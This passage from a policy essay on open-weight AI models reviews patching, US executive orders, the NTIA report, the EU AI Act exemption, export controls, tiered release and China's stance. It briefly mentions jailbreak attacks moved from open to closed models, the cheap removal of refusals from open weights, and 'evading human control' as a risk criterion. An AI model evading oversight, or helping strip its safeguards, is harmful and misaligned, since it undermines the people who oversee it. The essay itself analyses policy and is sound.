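| Does the solution work? | Usually completely | Often only partly, because nobody fully understands why the model misbehaves |
| Does it reach everyone? | Mostly, through automatic updates | Only people who choose to install it |

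They tentatively concluded that publication favours attackers more for AI models than for software. The most important difference for misuse is in patching. People want software patches because these usually protect them, but a safety patch for a model often removes an ability, and anyone who wants that ability will keep the old version.

Open-source software gets fixed less reliably than the table suggests. Seger and colleagues note that developers who build on it fail to apply updates more often than not. Careless users therefore pose much the same problem with models as with software. The comparison doesn't hold for malicious users, who have a copy of the model and no reason to fix it.

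In 2023, researchers developed attacks on Vicuna and Llama 2, then used them on closed models. The companies behind the closed models could add defences for all their customers at once, while every existing copy of Vicuna kept the flaw. Having many people examine open models was useful, but users of closed models got the quickest fixes.

Seger and colleagues thought open release helped least with simple bugs, where a bug bounty might do nearly as well, and more with behaviors nobody had predicted, some of which appear only after people retrain a model. This fits later evidence that researchers mostly needed weights for fine-tuning and for studying a model's internals.

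### The US executive order of October 2023

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. The text in the Federal Register (2023) introduced the term "dual-use foundation model" for a model that meets all of these conditions:

- Its developer trained it on broad data, generally by having it learn from the data itself without human labels.
- It has at least tens of billions of parameters.
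- People can use it in a wide range of contexts.
- It performs well, or "could be easily modified" to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security. The examples were helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, finding and exploiting software flaws, and evading human control.

A model could meet this definition even if its developer had added safeguards, because the definition depended on what somebody could turn the model into. That was sensible for open weights, because people can remove refusals cheaply.

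Developers of such models had to tell the government about their training plans, the results of their safety tests, who held the weights and how they protected them. The last item would have been awkward for a company that meant to put the weights online. But until the Commerce Department set better criteria, the duty covered only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. A common estimate of training computation is

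operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The largest Llama 2 model had 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 2 trillion tokens, which works out to about 8.4 × 10²³ training operations, less than 1% of the general threshold.

The order gave the Commerce Department 270 days to consult the public and report on models with widely available weights, including the risk that people would remove their safeguards. It did not restrict the release of weights. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office (White House, 2025), after the inquiry had finished.

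### The NTIA report of July 2024

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, ran the inquiry and received 332 comments, according to its *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report*. In a joint letter published during the consultation, Mozilla (2024) and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, urged "great caution" in regulating the publication of open models.

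NTIA's *FACT SHEET* (2024) advised the government to monitor the risks but not to restrict the weights of the models then available. NTIA found too little evidence of marginal risk to justify restrictions, but also too little evidence to rule out future ones. It added that a ban would prevent researchers from gathering the evidence needed to decide whether restrictions were justified.

Under the monitoring plan, officials would choose in advance a measurable sign of each danger, a threshold and a set of possible responses. They would also test closed models, because what those can do today is a good guide to what open models will do later. NTIA called the time between a closed model gaining an ability and open models matching it the "policymaking runway". Restrictions work best during this period, since nobody can remove an ability from circulation once an open model has it.

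NTIA also explained why size limits go out of date. Llama 3 8B, which came out after the executive order, beat the largest Llama 2 model on several benchmarks with about a ninth of the parameters. Only the Llama 2 model was large enough to meet the size criterion in the order's definition.

NTIA acknowledged that the plan had one large gap, because the government lacked the capacity to monitor many of these risks or respond to them. The AI Security Institute estimated from tests in July 2026 that the runway for hacking was four to seven months, shorter than the nine months the executive order had allowed just for writing the report.

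### The EU exemption for open-source models

Of these three texts, only the EU AI Act of 2024 imposes duties on developers of open models in 2026. Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation for regulators, give information about their models to companies that build on them, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of their training content. Article 53 exempts providers of free and open-source models from the first two duties. To qualify, a provider must let people access, use, modify and share the model, and must publish its weights and information about its architecture and use.

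The two remaining duties make sense, since outsiders can't use a model's weights to learn what it was trained on. The exemption also depends on the licence. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a licence that restricts use above a certain number of users doesn't count as free and open source, so Llama 2's limit of 700 million monthly users would disqualify it.

Even a properly licensed model loses the exemption if it poses a systemic risk. The Act presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations pose such a risk, as Toh and Jain note. The Commission can also designate other models. Providers of systemic-risk models must also test for and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. The Commission has been able to enforce the rules since August 2026.

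Like the American threshold, this one is a better measure of the computation used in training than of danger. Llama 2 used about a twelfth of the limit. The base model of DeepSeek-R1 uses 37 billion parameters per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the limit. Yet it performed close to the best closed models when it came out. Unless the Commission intervenes, a developer that trains efficiently can produce a dangerous model and stay below the threshold.

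A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply with the EU's AI Act. According to *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), the code's drafters recognised that providers can hardly monitor open models after release, and asked them to focus on safeguards, documentation and warnings beforehand. The Commission can also restrict a model's sale in Europe, but this wouldn't affect copies already downloaded.

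### American policy in 2025 and 2026

The Trump administration went further than NTIA and promoted open models. In Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025), Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, recalled that a year earlier policymakers in Washington "were debating a ban on open weight models". He wanted the United States to export them instead. The Department of Energy later launched the Genesis Open Models Initiative to support open models.

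The administration was stricter with closed models. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all its customers (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog called the legal basis unsettled, because it is unclear whether a company "exports" anything when its model answers a question from abroad.

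Trump also signed an order under which companies could give the government access to powerful models a month before release. An earlier draft would have asked for up to 90 days, according to the National Association of Manufacturers' *Trump Signs AI Model Executive Order*. By October the administration had a broader framework for AI models but had not published it. Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders therefore couldn't tell which models the framework covered.

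The June order supports both sides of the 2023 debate. A government could stop the use of a closed model within days, as critics of open weights want to be possible in an emergency. But customers around the world lost a tool because of a letter to one company, as people who fear concentrated power had warned.

### Commercial interests

By autumn 2026 the dispute had become a public argument between Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who wanted more American open models, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who favoured more caution. All the companies involved had something to gain. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises the main positions.

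| Party | Position | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Caution about open release of advanced models | Sells access to closed models, which compete with cheaper open ones |
| OpenAI | Keeps its leading models closed but has released gpt-oss | Sells access too, and may attract developers with its open models |
| Nvidia | More American open models | Sells the processors on which people train and run models |
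| Meta | Has released many models with open weights | Earns most of its money from advertising, and can reuse outsiders' improvements |
| Hugging Face | Open weights | Its business depends on people sharing models |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai | Open weights for many of their strongest models | Attract customers, investors and staff, and in Alibaba's case sell cloud services |

These interests are a reason to prefer evidence from people with less to gain, though they don't make anyone's argument wrong. On hacking, the British and American government testers, who sell no models, gave some support to Anthropic's warnings about Chinese models. However, the American testers work for a government that competes with China.

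### Safety tests and subsidies as alternatives to a ban

Some people in the United States wanted to restrict Chinese models specifically. MacCarthy (2026), in *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, argued for treating them like any other models, with mandatory safety testing. This approach is fairer than a ban based on nationality, and it could bind American companies that offer a Chinese model to their customers. But it would do little about someone who downloads the weights from a site abroad.

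In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) argued that a ban on open weights would leave the market to China, and proposed building safer American open models instead. The government would promise tens of billions of dollars for open models that met set standards for performance and safety, and would pay only when developers delivered them. Federal agencies would prefer these models when they needed to customise a model or run it on their own machines. Closed developers would sell the right to train on their models' answers. Stanford had trained Alpaca on such answers without permission.

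Hedlin expects American researchers to find safeguards that people can't easily remove, and to share them with other countries. This is possible, but tamper-resistant methods have done poorly in independent tests so far. An attacker can also choose the least protected model available, so a safer American one mostly protects people who weren't trying to cause harm. The plan would do more for competition, and perhaps for diplomacy, than for safety. Hedlin argues that the two governments would agree more easily on common standards for advanced open models if both had such models.

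### Export controls on published weights

Export rules require a licence to send a controlled item to a foreign buyer. This requirement is hard to apply to a file that anyone can download. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule on the export of advanced model weights, but it excluded open-weight models and closed models trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, according to King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips*. The Trump administration abandoned the rule four months later.

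An essay in Just Security predicted that controls on open models would be "porous and ineffective" and recommended choosing how to release each model according to its risks. Khawam thinks export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. Chip-making equipment is a good candidate, since it is much harder to copy than a file. Another essay in Just Security, from August 2026, accepts that such controls impose costs and delays but argues they can no longer determine who leads in AI.

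Chip controls may encourage open release. Chinese developers with too few processors struggle to serve customers while training their next model, but if they publish the weights, people can run the current model on their own hardware.

A law that required a licence to publish weights within the United States would face a different problem, the First Amendment's protection of speech. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, and advises legislators to build in the constitutional protections either way.

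### Tiered release

Several researchers have proposed opening models in stages instead of choosing between open and closed. Özcan and colleagues, of the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, argue that developers should open a model further only when they have credible evidence that they can manage its risks. They complain that one company can publish the kind of model that another considers too dangerous to release, and that Meta published no assessment of its latest open models against its own safety framework.

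Toh and Jain would let regulators or an independent body decide who gets access to a model:

| Tier | Intended use | Access |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Learning about AI | Open weights, with anonymous use allowed |
| 2 | Research and product development | Registration and usage controls, with open or gated weights |
| 3 | The most capable systems | Approved organisations only, with records of use and no public weights |

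They would score each system on its capability, its autonomy, the possible consequences in its field, and its purpose and proven safety. The system would then go into the highest tier it reached on any of these. A small model that could run for long periods and act on its own might therefore go into tier 3, even if its test scores were modest.

Autonomy is difficult to assess before release because it depends partly on software that other people add. Hanna Foerster, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, made this point in an interview with Hall in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*. She thinks much of the danger comes from the program that lets a model run code or open files. Somebody could download a tier 2 model and turn it into a tier 3 agent, and the regulator couldn't move it to the higher tier afterwards.

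It is easier to relax restrictions over time. In a staged release, a developer can publish the weights once defenders have caught up or better models have made the model less dangerous. The two-week delay before GLM-5.3's release was a short version of this. Longer delays probably require a common rule, because a company that waits alone loses customers to its rivals. As of 2025, Özcan and colleagues found no standard that developers generally followed.

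### China's unsettled position

On 17 July 2026 Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that countries should encourage open source and sharing. He then turned to awareness of risk and ensuring "security and controllability". Because of this second point, Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, disagrees with some observers' conclusion that China had committed itself to open weights. China's 2023 rules on generative AI also give equal weight to development and security. Webster thinks the government wants both and hasn't decided how to balance them.

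Chinese officials could stop the country's companies from publishing weights, but open release has served China well so far. It has put Chinese technology into products around the world and undercut American companies' prices. In *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, Sharma (2026) compares the strategy with Huawei's in telecoms, where the profit comes from equipment and services sold with the cheap product.

Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would lead the Chinese government to crack down. The strongest models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware, and anyone who used one to organise a protest would still have to reach people on platforms that check users' identities. Cyberattacks on Chinese interests seem more likely to prompt a crackdown. When Webster wrote this in mid-August, British and American testers still rated recent Chinese models well behind the best closed ones at hacking. Z.ai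 released GLM-5.3's weights eight days later, so the government may already have more reason to act.

### The arguments of 2023 after China took the lead

In 2023 the advice to keep weights private applied mainly to a few Western companies. If Meta and Mistral had followed it, there would have been far fewer capable open models. Hall reports that by August 2026, seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were Chinese models with open weights, so American restraint would now make much less difference. Ion Stoica of the University of California, Berkeley, a co-founder of Databricks, told Hall that restricting American developers was unlikely to keep such abilities from malicious people elsewhere. That is a good argument against the United States acting alone, but it doesn't rule out an agreement with China.

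Critics of Meta once worried that its open models would strengthen China, and Özcan and colleagues mention allegations that the Chinese military had used them despite Meta's licence. Chinese companies now publish better open models than American companies do, so withholding American weights would deny China little. The more common worry in Washington now is that other countries will build on Chinese models.

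This has complicated the argument about concentrated power. Open weights still limit what a few American companies can charge or forbid, but users may come to depend on Chinese developers for updates and cloud services. Webster notes that the models also have some political discipline built into their weights. Still, users are in a stronger position with a downloaded model than with a hosted one. If Z.ai closed tomorrow, its users could keep running GLM-5.3, an option Anthropic's customers did not have in June.

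The argument that open weights let more people examine a model for flaws has changed least. British and American officials and Anthropic's researchers could all test Z.ai's models in depth because the weights were public, and Z.ai could not have stopped them from publishing what they found. The alternatives that Seger and colleagues proposed would be harder to arrange with a Chinese company, which would have to give foreign auditors private access to an unreleased model.
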